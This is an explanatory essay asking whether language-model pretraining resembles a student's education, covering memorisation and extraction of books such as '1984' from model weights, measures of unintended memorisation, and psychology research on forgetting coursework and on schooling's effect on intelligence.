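# Does pretraining resemble a student's education? General ability, retained facts and memorised text in language models

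## The comparison between pretraining and schooling

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets much of its ability from pretraining. In this first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Popular explanations often liken pretraining to a student's education. A student forgets dates, formulas and the wording of textbooks, but comes away able to read, argue and solve problems. On this account, a model also loses its training text but keeps a general ability, so people should not think of it as a store of documents to search.

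Whether the comparison is right matters for deciding how far to trust an answer that a model gives without looking anything up, and whether developers could remove a model's facts and leave its reasoning intact. It also matters in court, where authors say that models contain copies of their books. But people who use the comparison are usually making several claims at once, some of which could be true while others are false.

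### How pretraining works

Developers begin by collecting text, such as web pages, books and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them to calculate the probability of each possible next token in a sequence.

At the start of training, the model's predictions are close to random. OpenAI, in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025), gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". An untrained model might continue it with anything. After training, the model gives high probabilities to "right", "around" and "back".

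The training program gets from one state to the other by repeating a short loop. Each time, it feeds the model another stretch of text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka writes this as p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The program then scores the prediction, usually with cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a hundred gives an error of about 6.6 bits. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

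Nobody has to mark the answers, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next token in the text. A chunk of 1,001 tokens yields 1,000 predictions to score. Raschka points out that people still shape the result by choosing the sources, filtering them and removing duplicates.

The loop runs for a very long time. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) at Intel trained a model of only 1 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The largest model in *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) has 69 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. When pretraining ends, the developer keeps the weights and could delete all the training text without changing how the model runs. Later stages of training turn the text predictor into a helpful assistant.

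According to Raschka, practice at guessing the next token can produce something like an education because good guesses depend on many kinds of regularity at once. To continue "The capital of France is", a model needs a common sentence pattern and an association between France and Paris. To finish a piece of computer code, it may need to keep track of variable names from many lines earlier. The model processes all text with the same weights, so adjusting them for one passage also changes its predictions for related passages. This is how it can write a sensible sentence that appears nowhere in its training text.

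### Weights and context

While answering, a model can also use the text in its context window, which holds the user's question, any document the user has pasted in, and the answer so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the company's documentation, likens this to "working memory" and contrasts it with the model's training corpus. Anthropic's tutorial *Parametric memory and context* uses the term "parametric memory" for what the weights hold, and describes the facts that a model can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text.

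A language model stores far less detail about its training text than about the text in its context window. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 holds about 0.07 bits in its weights for each of the 15 trillion tokens it trained on. For each token in its context window, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy, an AI researcher, described the contents of the weights as a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. He said that a model's answers about a book will often be roughly correct, but that they get much better when the whole chapter is pasted in.

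Researchers borrow the terms "closed-book" and "open-book" from exams. A model answers a closed-book question from its weights alone, and an open-book question with the source text in its context window. The student comparison concerns closed-book performance. When a chatbot searches the web and quotes a page accurately, it is answering an open-book question, so its accuracy is not evidence of what the model retained from pretraining.

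### Who makes the comparison

AI companies often compare pretraining to schooling, usually to deny that their models keep copies of their training data. In a statement to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, Google said that models learn as humans do when they acquire skills through reading, and that the training data does not stay in the model. In a 2025 explainer, OpenAI denied that its models retain copies of their training data and compared ChatGPT to a teacher who, after long study, can explain concepts without reproducing the original materials. In an earlier document, from October 2024, OpenAI used the slogan "learning machines, not databases" but conceded that models may occasionally repeat widely quoted content, which is hard to reconcile with its flat denial in 2025.

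Others outside the companies make similar arguments. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, compares training to a person who reads many books, without memorising them, to understand grammar, plot structure or artistic style. It adds that nobody can view a copyrighted text by looking at a model's parameters. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said of such systems that "they're not storing any text", a remark that the education researcher Stephen Downes quotes with approval.

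People also compare human reading to the training of a language model. In February 2026 the Apple newsletter TidBITS published *Reading Doesn’t Fill a Database, It Trains Your Internal LLM*, whose writer admits to forgetting nearly everything they read but takes comfort in the thought that each article still adjusts some internal weights. The first reader to reply objected that a brain is unlike a language model, because some models have reproduced entire books.

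The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang is sceptical of the whole comparison. In a passage that Punya Mishra quotes in *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web* (2023), Chiang observes that teachers do not treat rote memorisation as a sign of real learning, so ChatGPT looks like a student who has understood its sources when it rephrases them. His alternative explanation is lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, as a JPEG image does. This is a good objection to treating paraphrase as evidence of understanding. Neither a student who has understood a page nor a blurred photocopy of it reproduces the exact words, so paraphrase cannot show which of the two a model resembles, and evidence of ability has to come from tests of ability.

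Karpathy's version is the most careful. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining is "doing two things that are unrelated". The network picks up knowledge, and it is also "becoming intelligent": by working through the patterns in internet text, it forms small internal procedures, including the ability to learn a new task from examples in its context window. Karpathy complains that models have so much knowledge that they rely on it too heavily, and would like to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core", whereas in the companies' version the facts fade away and leave the ability behind. Whether the two things are unrelated is disputed. Raschka holds that memorised fragments and general patterns do not separate cleanly even within a single generated sentence.

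### The saying about what remains

The thought behind the comparison is much older than language models, and it usually travels under Albert Einstein's name. Google Arts & Culture's *8 Albert Einstein Quotes*, for instance, credits Einstein with the line that education is what remains after one has forgotten what one learned in school. Einstein did use the line, but as somebody else's. Einstein, in *On Education*, an address given in Albany, New York, attributed it to an unnamed "wit". The speech goes on to argue that gymnastics and walking fit a young man for any physical work, that training the mind does the same for mental work, and that schools should put "general ability for independent thinking and judgement" ahead of special knowledge. (Some copies date the address to 1931. The quotation collection WIST (2024) gives 15 October 1936, which must be right, since the occasion was the tercentenary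 of American higher education and Harvard dates from 1636.)

Nobody seems to know who came up with the line. Garson O'Toole (2013), in *culture is what remains when all else is forgotten*, and the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg tried to trace it on an American Dialect Society mailing list. Nunberg found that the Italian historian Gaetano Salvemini quoted it in 1908, with "culture" in place of "education" and without naming an author. The French politician Édouard Herriot credited it to a Japanese educator, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg used it in a speech in Munich in 1949. A 1949 dictionary of humorous quotations credits the seventeenth-century marquis George Savile, but O'Toole could not substantiate this. The Swedish text *Att växa som människa* attributes much the same view to the writer Ellen Key.

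The line's popularity is not evidence that it is true. Einstein told the audience in Albany that his speech rested only on his personal experience as a student and a teacher. The psychologist B. F. Skinner (1964) repeated the line in its best-known English form in *New methods and new aims in teaching*: "Education is what survives when what has been learned has been forgotten." Skinner also said that schools teach intellectual skills and attitudes mainly as by-products of teaching content, a point that the comparison with language models tends to leave out. He hoped that by 1984 teachers would have learned to teach them directly. If skills are by-products of content, students acquire the ability by learning facts, even if they later forget those facts. It is an open question whether anyone could acquire the ability without learning the facts.

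### The argument in four steps

Put as an argument, the student comparison runs roughly like this:

1. Students lose most of the details they study and keep a general ability.
2. A model's weights are far too small to hold its training text.
3. So what remains after pretraining is general ability, and not facts.
4. Ability can exist without the facts.

The comparison rests on a sensible idea. A pattern that helps with millions of passages reduces the prediction error on all of them, while a detail that occurs once reduces it on only one, so training should favour the pattern if room in the weights is scarce. Room is scarce, since the Intel model had 4,000 training tokens for every parameter.

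The weak point is the inference that weights too small to hold the training text do not hold facts. Limited room means the weights cannot hold everything, but it does not determine what they do hold. A fact takes up far less space than all the sentences that state it, and a well-known fact appears repeatedly in training text, so it behaves much more like a common pattern than a stray detail. The companies themselves do not take the third step. Anthropic's tutorial assumes that models can recite facts, and the R Street Institute says that a model's "knowledge" sits in its parameters.

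Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "not a database", which can mean four things. It can mean that a model is not a searchable store, a system that holds items separately so that a user can look up, list, trace or change each one alone. It can also mean that a model holds no verbatim text, that it holds no facts, or that its abilities are separable from whatever facts it does hold.

These claims are independent of each other. A person who knows a long poem by heart has the exact words but may have to start from the first line to reach the fourth verse. Most adults know that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius but could not quote the sentence that taught them. Separability is a different sort of claim, since it concerns what would happen if the facts were absent. A model that holds a vast number of facts could reason just as well without them, or much worse. Each claim therefore needs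 its own test. The tests are, in turn, estimates of how much the weights can hold, attempts to extract training text, closed-book quizzes, and experiments with models that have few facts to work from.

### One novel, four requests

To illustrate the differences, suppose a model's training text included George Orwell's *1984*, and a user who has no copy to paste in makes four requests.

| Request | What a good answer would show | Claim at stake |
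|---|---|---|
| Continue a passage from the novel word for word | The weights hold the exact text | No verbatim text |
| Say where Winston Smith, the main character, works | The weights hold the fact | No facts |
| Name the document that supplied that fact | The model keeps track of its sources | No searchable store |
| Write a new story in the same manner | The model has a general ability | Ability separable from facts |

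The request for a source is the one most likely to mislead. A model may well reply that the fact comes from *1984* because text about Winston Smith usually mentions the novel, but this doesn't show where the model learned it. It may have learned Winston's job from the novel, a study guide or a film review, and Raschka notes that pretraining does not usually require a model to return the document behind each token. The new story could also mislead, because a convincing imitation of Orwell could contain whole phrases from his work. A reader would have to compare it with the novel before counting it as evidence of ability. If the model also knows the plot, a good story cannot show that the ability would survive without that knowledge. A model that wrote well but got the plot wrong would be better evidence that it would.

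*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The paper distinguishes memorisation, which means that information about specific training text is in the weights, from extraction, which means getting the model to output that text and so proves that it was there. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* almost entirely. Patel's average of 0.07 bits per token is for a model from the same family with the same number of parameters, so a model can retain very little about the typical page and still memorise nearly all of one novel.

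## What counts as retaining a fact

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce long stretches of *1984*, which few human readers could do. Most readers instead retain the plot, a few facts about Winston Smith, or an ability to recognise political euphemism. Whether a model "remembers" its training text therefore depends on the kind of retention meant, and the comparison with a student involves at least five kinds.

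| Kind of retention | What it is | Someone who has kept it from *1984* can |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | The exact words in their order | Recite the opening sentence |
| Gist | The meaning of a particular passage, without its wording | Say that the novel opens on a cold April day as the clocks strike thirteen |
| Fact | A piece of information that does not depend on any one wording | Say that Winston works at the Ministry of Truth, however someone phrases the question |
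| Source | Where, when or how the information arrived | Say whether they learned of Winston's job from the novel, a film or a lesson |
| Skill | An ability that carries over to new cases | Write a new story in Orwell's manner |

### Memory for words, facts and sources

Psychologists distinguish verbatim memory from gist because people often lose one and keep the other. *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* gives the example of a reader who sees "The man was bitten by the dog" and later knows that a dog bit a man, but not that the sentence was in the passive. Such readers may also "recognise" a sentence they never saw because its meaning fits. A study by Christiaansen, described in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, found that people retained the main character of a prose passage best, then the paragraph,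 then the gist of individual sentences, and the wording of those sentences least.

Remembering gist means remembering the general meaning of a particular passage, but a person can know where Winston works without remembering any passage that mentions it. To test for a fact, an examiner should therefore ask the question in several ways and mark the answers by their meaning.

People easily forget where they learned something. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, of events in a person's own life, from semantic memory, the organised knowledge of words, their meanings and the rules for using them. Renoult and Rugg report in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* that Tulving thought semantic memory held no record of how its content was acquired. He also thought classroom learning had much more to do with semantic than episodic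 memory. The distinction depends on how a person remembers something, not only on what it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives the example of someone who knows about a childhood visit to the CN Tower only because their parents described it. This person has a semantic memory of an event in their own life.

The claim that "the details fade" is ambiguous, because "details" could mean the lessons or the facts learned in them. A student who has forgotten every biology lesson but can still explain photosynthesis has kept the facts. This is how education normally works, and it is not evidence that facts fade.

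Remembering the source of an item is harder than remembering the item itself, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, and source memory gets less accurate when the sources resemble each other. Pretraining keeps no record of which document a model learned something from, so in this respect a model's knowledge looks like semantic memory.

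### Knowing that and knowing how

Psychologists classify skills such as riding a bicycle separately, as procedural memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as know-how that people usually acquire gradually, through repeated practice. In the standard classification, a person could in principle bring the content of episodic and semantic memories to consciousness, but this need not be true of a skill. Nobody knows how to test whether a language model can bring content to consciousness, so a practical substitute is to check whether it can state the content.

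The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a similar line between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He argued that learning more truths about a game would not by itself make a poor player good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* also recounts his version of the argument for reasoning, adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too and still does not see it, so the teacher adds another truth, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to use it, not having an extra piece of information.

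Some philosophers, known as intellectualists, disagree. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. But someone could watch a swimmer, learn from an instructor that this is a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists usually reply that a person who knows how to swim grasps the same truth in a distinctively practical way, an idea critics find obscure. One reply to Carroll's puzzle is that a student who cannot draw the inference has not really understood the word "if".

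Even if Ryle is right, his arguments show at most that facts are not enough for a skill. The last step of the student comparison also requires that a skill can exist without facts. Knowing the rules of chess does not make someone a good player, but someone who knows none of them cannot play at all.

The psychologists' categories do not separate facts from reasoning either. Tulving's definition of semantic memory included rules, formulas and algorithms, and he held that it allows inference and generalisation. Ryle's remark that people learn truths fairly suddenly and skills by degrees does not help distinguish the two in a language model, which learns both through the same long series of small adjustments to its weights.

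### Searchable stores

A searchable store, such as a library catalogue, should pass four tests:

- **Look up:** a user can ask for an item and find out whether it is there.
- **List:** a user can get a complete inventory of the contents.
- **Trace:** a user can find out where each item came from.
- **Change:** a user can correct or delete one item and leave the others as they were.

A pretrained model partly passes the first test, since a user can ask where Winston Smith works and get an answer. But the model calculates probabilities for the next token after any prompt, so it can produce an equally fluent answer when it does not have the fact, whereas a catalogue would return an empty result.

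No command lists everything a model has retained. To find out which books were stored in the weights, Cooper and colleagues needed the text of each book, which they checked piece by piece. Their experiments on 200 of the nearly 200,000 books in the Books3 collection took the equivalent of 394 days on a single graphics chip. The task would be harder for someone without a copy of the book, because the model might need a thousand attempts to produce some of the passages, and that person couldn't tell which attempt was correct.

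Tracing a recited passage to its source is also difficult. Even when a model recites a passage that is in Books3, Cooper and colleagues do not claim to know that it came from there, since the same words may have reached the training data through another collection or a web page that quoted them. Changing a single item is difficult because the model uses the same weights for everything else.

A model may contain a text even though it is not a searchable store. If someone compresses *1984* into an archive file, nobody can read a line of it by inspecting the file, yet the file contains every word. An object contains information about a text if having the object reduces the additional information needed to reconstruct the text. The R Street Institute points out that nobody can view a copyrighted work by looking at a model's parameters, but this is equally true of the archive, so it doesn't show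 that the text is absent.

Human memory would also fail the four tests, yet psychologists still describe it as storage. In the mid-twentieth century, Karl Lashley's experiments with brain lesions supported the view that memories are spread widely through the brain. More recent work has found neurons involved in particular memories in specific regions, though these neurons are part of broader networks. Researchers did not conclude from either result that the brain contains no memories.

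### Extraction

The usual way to show that a model contains a particular text is to make the model produce it. In the standard method, discoverable extraction, a tester takes a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, and splits it in half into a prefix and a suffix. The tester gives the model the prefix and generates a continuation by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. The extraction succeeds if the continuation matches the suffix exactly.

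Testing for memorisation with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gives a yes-or-no answer that can be misleading. Suppose a model is almost certain of 49 tokens in a 50-token passage, but at the remaining position it gives the correct token a probability of 45% and a rival 50%. Greedy decoding picks the rival, so the test records a failure. A chatbot usually samples from the probabilities instead, so its users would see the exact passage nearly half the time. Hayes and colleagues pointed out this problem in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), and warned that the figures in developers' reports, which often rely on greedy decoding, could differ substantially from what users encounter.

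Their alternative, probabilistic extraction, measures how likely the model is to produce the suffix. If z is a passage whose prefix has a tokens and whose suffix has j tokens, the probability P of generating the exact suffix is

P = ∏ Pr(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), for t from a + 1 to a + j.

The symbol ∏ means that the terms are multiplied. The terms are the same probabilities that the training program scores, so a tester can get them all by running the whole passage through the model once, without generating any text.

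The product shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. If the model gives every token a probability of 90%, P is about 0.5% for a 50-token suffix (0.9^50) and about 0.003% for a 100-token suffix. A probability of 0.5% is extremely high for 50 exact tokens in a row. A model that gave each correct token a 50% probability, which would already be good prediction, would produce a 50-token suffix about once in a quadrillion attempts.

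P also determines how many attempts extraction would take. The chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − P)ⁿ, so to have a chance c of at least one success, a tester needs

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − P).

If P is 0.5%, it takes about 135 attempts to have an even chance of getting the text and about 580 to have a 95% chance. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 completes a famous line about "careless people" from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 35%. Seven attempts would give a 95% chance of getting it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restates the formula and describes a looser version that also accepts approximate copies.

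Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1% as the value of P above which a passage counts as memorised, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They checked this threshold on text that the models could not have memorised. In a novel published in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended, no passage reached even a ten-trillionth of one percent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The threshold is therefore very cautious and probably misses some memorised text.

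### Unintended memorisation

Extraction records what a model can produce, whatever the reason. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues try to isolate what the model retains about particular examples, as opposed to what it has learned about text in general. They call this quantity unintended memorisation and define it as

H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂).

X is the training data. Θ is the underlying process that produced it, including the grammar of the language, the rules of arithmetic and everything else that makes one text more likely than another. Θ̂ is the trained model. H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is therefore how much information is needed to specify the training data for someone who already knows the general patterns. The second is how much is needed if that person also has the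 trained model. The difference is the information the model adds about these particular texts. Morris and colleagues treat the rest of the model's information about its training data as generalisation.

Nobody has access to Θ, and there is only one dataset and one model, so Morris and colleagues estimate the quantity by compression. The better a model predicts a passage, the fewer bits the passage takes up, because the number of bits equals the model's total prediction error. For ordinary text, they replace Θ with a reference model trained on a larger collection that includes the same data. They then compare how many bits a passage takes with the reference model alone and with whichever predicts it better, the reference model or the model being studied.

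Suppose the reference model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of one half. The passage takes 50 bits to encode. If the trained model gives each token 90%, the passage takes only 7.6 bits, so the trained model has memorised about 42 bits of it. If both models gave each token 90%, the memorised amount would be zero, even though both could recite the passage equally well. Morris and colleagues add up these amounts to estimate how much a model's weights can hold.

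### Four hard cases

Morris and colleagues imagine a training example that asks for 2 to the power 100 and gives the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that later produces this number has passed the extraction test. But a model that can do arithmetic would get the same answer without having seen it, and their definition would then count the answer as generalisation. We can't tell from the output alone whether the model memorised the number or calculated it. Asking for several other powers, including some unlikely to appear in any training text, would be more informative, since a model that had only memorised the one answer would get them wrong.

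If a user tells a model to repeat "cat" a thousand times, the output may well match a string in its training data, but the information came from the prompt. Morris and colleagues cite research showing that a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any string. Extraction tests reduce this problem by prompting only with the text that precedes the passage in the original, though that text can also give the answer away. Cooper and colleagues noticed raised probabilities at a point in Sarah Silverman's memoir where one sentence occurs four times in a row, but the probabilities did not reach the threshold.

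Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted passages from its weights that appear in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They included verses from the King James Bible and a quotation from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Both appear all over the internet, so Phi 4 very probably memorised them from sources other than Coates's book. Similarly, a model that can recite the first line of *1984* need not have been trained on the novel. The two definitions may give different results here. A reference model trained on the same web pages would also have learned the quotation, so unintended memorisation would be close to zero even though the model can recite the words perfectly.

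There are thousands of ways to say that Winston Smith works at the Ministry of Truth. If a model always gave the right answer but spread its probability evenly over 2,000 phrasings, each would have a probability of 0.05%, half the threshold for extraction. The test would miss a fact that the model had retained. The other definition would probably not count the fact either, since the reference model would also have learned something so widely repeated.

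The last case matters most for the student comparison. Morris and colleagues count widely known facts, as well as abilities, as generalisation, so a model that generalises more and memorises less by their measure has not necessarily swapped facts for reasoning.

### What success and failure show

Output alone does not prove memorisation, because a model may reproduce text by calculation, by copying its prompt or by predicting something obvious. Morris and colleagues trained small models on deduplicated web text, then gave them 32-token prefixes and checked whether they reproduced the exact continuations. As the training set grew, the success rate on training text fell until it almost exactly matched the rate on 10,000 unseen passages, so the remaining successes came from good prediction.

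This does not weaken the finding about *1984*. Nobody could predict page after page of a novel word for word from a general knowledge of English, and Cooper and colleagues found nothing comparable for books the models had not seen. Extraction is strong evidence of memorisation when the passage is long and distinctive, the prompt does not supply it, and the same method fails on text the model has not seen.

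A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. A longer prefix can bring out text that a short one misses: the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about an eighth with a 50-token prefix to nearly four-fifths with 800 tokens. The sampling method also matters. Cooper and colleagues let the model choose only among its 40 most probable tokens at each step, so if one token of the true text ranks forty-first, the probability of extracting the passage is exactly zero, however probable the other tokens are. A model can also retain traces of a text that it cannot reproduce. Morris and colleagues sometimes identified a model's training passages from its predictions with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though they could not extract any of those passages.

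Cooper and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3.1 70B reconstruct Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in its training data. The model reproduced none of the text, but they thought its output was clearly influenced by the book. A test for exact wording scores this as zero, even if the model has kept some of the gist.

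## What students forget and what they keep

The student comparison starts from the claim that people forget most of the details they study but keep a general ability. Psychologists have investigated both parts of this claim for more than a century. They have tested former students on old coursework, sometimes decades later, and studied whether school improves thinking in general or only the knowledge and skills it teaches.

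### Forgetting a list of syllables

The steep "forgetting curve" in psychology textbooks describes the loss of exact wording. Around 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised rows of thirteen nonsense syllables and relearned them after delays of about 20 minutes to 31 days. He also tried lines of Byron's *Don Juan*, but their meanings varied too much for careful measurement.

Ebbinghaus scored himself by savings, the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed when he learned a list again. If L is the time a list takes at first and Lₜ is the time it takes after a delay t, the savings score is

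Q = (L − Lₜ) / L.

A list that took 25 minutes to learn at first and 20 minutes to relearn the next day would give a score of 20%, the share of time saved. This measure can detect memories that a recall test misses, because a person who cannot recite any of the list may still relearn it faster than they would learn a new one.

Murre and Dros repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015). Dros, then 22, spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists of Dutch-sounding syllables.

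| Delay | Savings, Ebbinghaus | Savings, Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Dros scored 4% after 31 days, much lower than the 26% and 20% scored by two people in an earlier German replication. He had learned all the lists for that delay near the start of the experiment, when he was learning faster, and adjusting for this raises his score to about 14%.

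Ebbinghaus summarised his own results with the formula

Q = 1.84 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84),

where t is the delay in minutes and the logarithm is to base 10. It gives 58% after 19 minutes and 21% after 31 days. After a year it would give 17%, though nobody in these experiments waited that long and Ebbinghaus offered the formula only as shorthand for his data. Most of the loss happens early, and what survives the first few days fades slowly.

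Murre and Dros illustrate a weakness of savings scores with an imaginary person who can learn any row in one reading but forgets it within ten minutes. This person would have a perfect score, because relearning begins with reading the row again. A bigger problem for the student comparison is that Ebbinghaus used nonsense syllables, which schools do not teach. His curve is good evidence that people quickly forget arbitrary strings of sounds, but it doesn't show how well they remember what they learned about photosynthesis or the French Revolution.

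### Forgetting a course

Following the same students for half a century is hard, so researchers usually compare people who finished the same subject at different times. Harry Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic memory content in permastore*, tested the Spanish vocabulary, grammar and reading comprehension of 733 people who had learned the language at school up to 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used it since.

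Former Spanish students' test scores fell steeply for the first three to six years, stayed level for up to 30 years and then declined again. Bahrick inferred that an item either disappears within about six years or lasts for more than 25, and called the lasting state "permastore". How much people kept depended mainly on how well they had first learned Spanish. Those who had earned high grades and taken several courses still scored 80% on some of the tests after 50 years. In later work on school mathematics, Bahrick argued that students could retain dramatically more over a lifetime if they spread their learning over a longer period, according to Education Week's *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge* (1991).

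The psychologist Ulric Neisser explained the level stretch differently. He suggested that people keep a schema, a general outline of the subject, and use it to rebuild details they have lost. A former student might pick the right Spanish word from a list because it looks right, without remembering the word itself. If Neisser is correct, Bahrick's results support the student comparison, since former students would have lost the details and be answering from more general knowledge.

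Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested Neisser's idea on 373 people who had taken a cognitive psychology course at Britain's Open University between 3 and 125 months earlier. As they expected, the names of researchers, which fit poorly into any outline, faded faster than concepts. When former students had to fill in a missing word from its first letter, their recall of names dropped to its long-term level within about 15 months, and their recall of concepts within about 39 months. Memory for general facts, such as the behaviourists' view of learning as passive, showed no steady decline over the ten years. Neither did memory for research methods, which the students had practised by running experiments.

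But other results in the same study suggest that students keep more than an outline. Their memory for specific facts, such as what a particular computer program could do, fell by less than three percentage points between the shortest delay and the longest. They could also still recall some names. One question asked for an early German psychologist, whose name begins with E, who studied the learning of nonsense syllables. A general sense of psychology is not enough to produce the name Ebbinghaus, and people who had not taken the course scored essentially zero on such questions.

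The former students knew less than their scores suggest. They scored about 65% on general facts, but they were choosing between true and false, so a person who knew nothing would get about half the answers right. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 30%. By the same calculation, they knew about 50% of the material on research methods, where they scored 75% and also chose between two answers. Conway and colleagues tested nobody sooner than three months after the course, and some of the loss had probably happened by then. About half the participants were volunteers, who may have remembered more than their classmates.

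People's confidence fell much faster than their accuracy. Years after the course, many marked their answers as guesses, yet those answers were right more often than chance. The TidBITS writer who reported forgetting nearly everything they had read may therefore have kept more than they thought. Feeling that you have forgotten something is poor evidence for the first step of the student comparison, though it is probably why that step sounds so obvious.

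In studies of general and medical education, after one year students typically keep two-thirds to three-quarters of what they knew, and after two years slightly less than half. Custers and ten Cate (2011) tested medical students and doctors in the Netherlands (*Very long-term retention of basic science knowledge in doctors after graduation*). The students answered about 40% of the questions correctly, and doctors with many years of practice answered 25–30%. Knowledge that the doctors had stopped using stayed mostly intact for a year and a half to two years, then faded gradually. After 25 years or more, they still answered 15–20% of such questions correctly, roughly two-fifths to a half of the students' score.

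Most of these studies deliberately chose material that people had stopped using. The American Federation of Teachers' *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* points out that someone who reads popular history books may know more history at 30 than at 20. People also encounter everyday facts again and again, which is why adults who have forgotten the chemistry of digestion still know what a stomach is for.

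### Whether school raises general ability

The other half of the claim is that education leaves a general ability behind. Researchers usually look for it with intelligence tests, scaled so that the average score is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People with more schooling score higher, but this may be because more able children stay in education longer. To find out whether schooling itself raises scores, researchers need to compare people whose schooling differed for reasons other than ability, or adjust for ability.

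Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from studies that used three such designs, with more than 600,000 participants in all.

| Design | How it works | Gain per extra year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test scores | Compare people with different amounts of education, allowing for an intelligence test they took before | 1.2 points | The earlier test measures ability imperfectly |
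| Change in the law | Compare people before and after a country raised the number of compulsory years | 2.1 points | Applies mainly to people who would otherwise have left early |
| School entry date | Compare children of nearly the same age who fall on either side of a cut-off birthday | 5.2 points | Nobody had tested whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

One of the law-change studies used a 1960s reform in Norway that added two years of compulsory school, starting earlier in some municipalities than in others. Each extra year raised the scores of young men tested on entering military service by about 3.7 IQ points. Across studies of this type, the gains did not shrink with age, even in people of about 70.

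Studies that rely on earlier test scores probably overstate the gain. Two children may get the same mark at age ten although one is more able, and the abler child is more likely to go to university, so a difference that already existed is attributed to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this in data on people born in Britain in 1970. It also corrects for an opposite error, because the adult numeracy test was too coarse to distinguish the best performers. Its estimate for higher education is 0.4 points a year, or a little over one point for a three-year degree. The correction does not affect the studies of school entry dates or changes in the law, so the evidence that ordinary schooling raises scores is much stronger than the evidence about universities.

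### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists often divide the abilities these tests measure into two kinds. Tests of fluid intelligence measure reasoning, memory or speed on problems that need no outside knowledge, such as finding the shape that completes a pattern. Tests of crystallised intelligence measure accumulated knowledge, such as the meanings of words. The "general ability" in the student comparison sounds most like fluid intelligence, because a person who had forgotten every fact could in theory still have it.

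School appears to improve both fluid and crystallised intelligence. In the studies of changes in the law, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found a gain of 2.3 points a year on fluid tests and 1.0 on crystallised tests, a difference that could easily be chance. In the studies of school entry dates, the gains were 5.1 and 5.4. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) likewise found that 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 gained in fluid intelligence, crystallised intelligence and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

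A gain on fluid tests might still come from knowledge. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* says the main purpose of schooling is to train particular kinds of knowledge and skill, and suggests that these can help people on memory and reasoning tests by giving them better strategies.

It is also unclear what a higher total score means. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this overlap *g*, for general intelligence. If education raised *g*, every test score should rise in proportion to how strongly it depends on *g*. If education instead taught separate skills, only some scores would rise, but the total would still go up.

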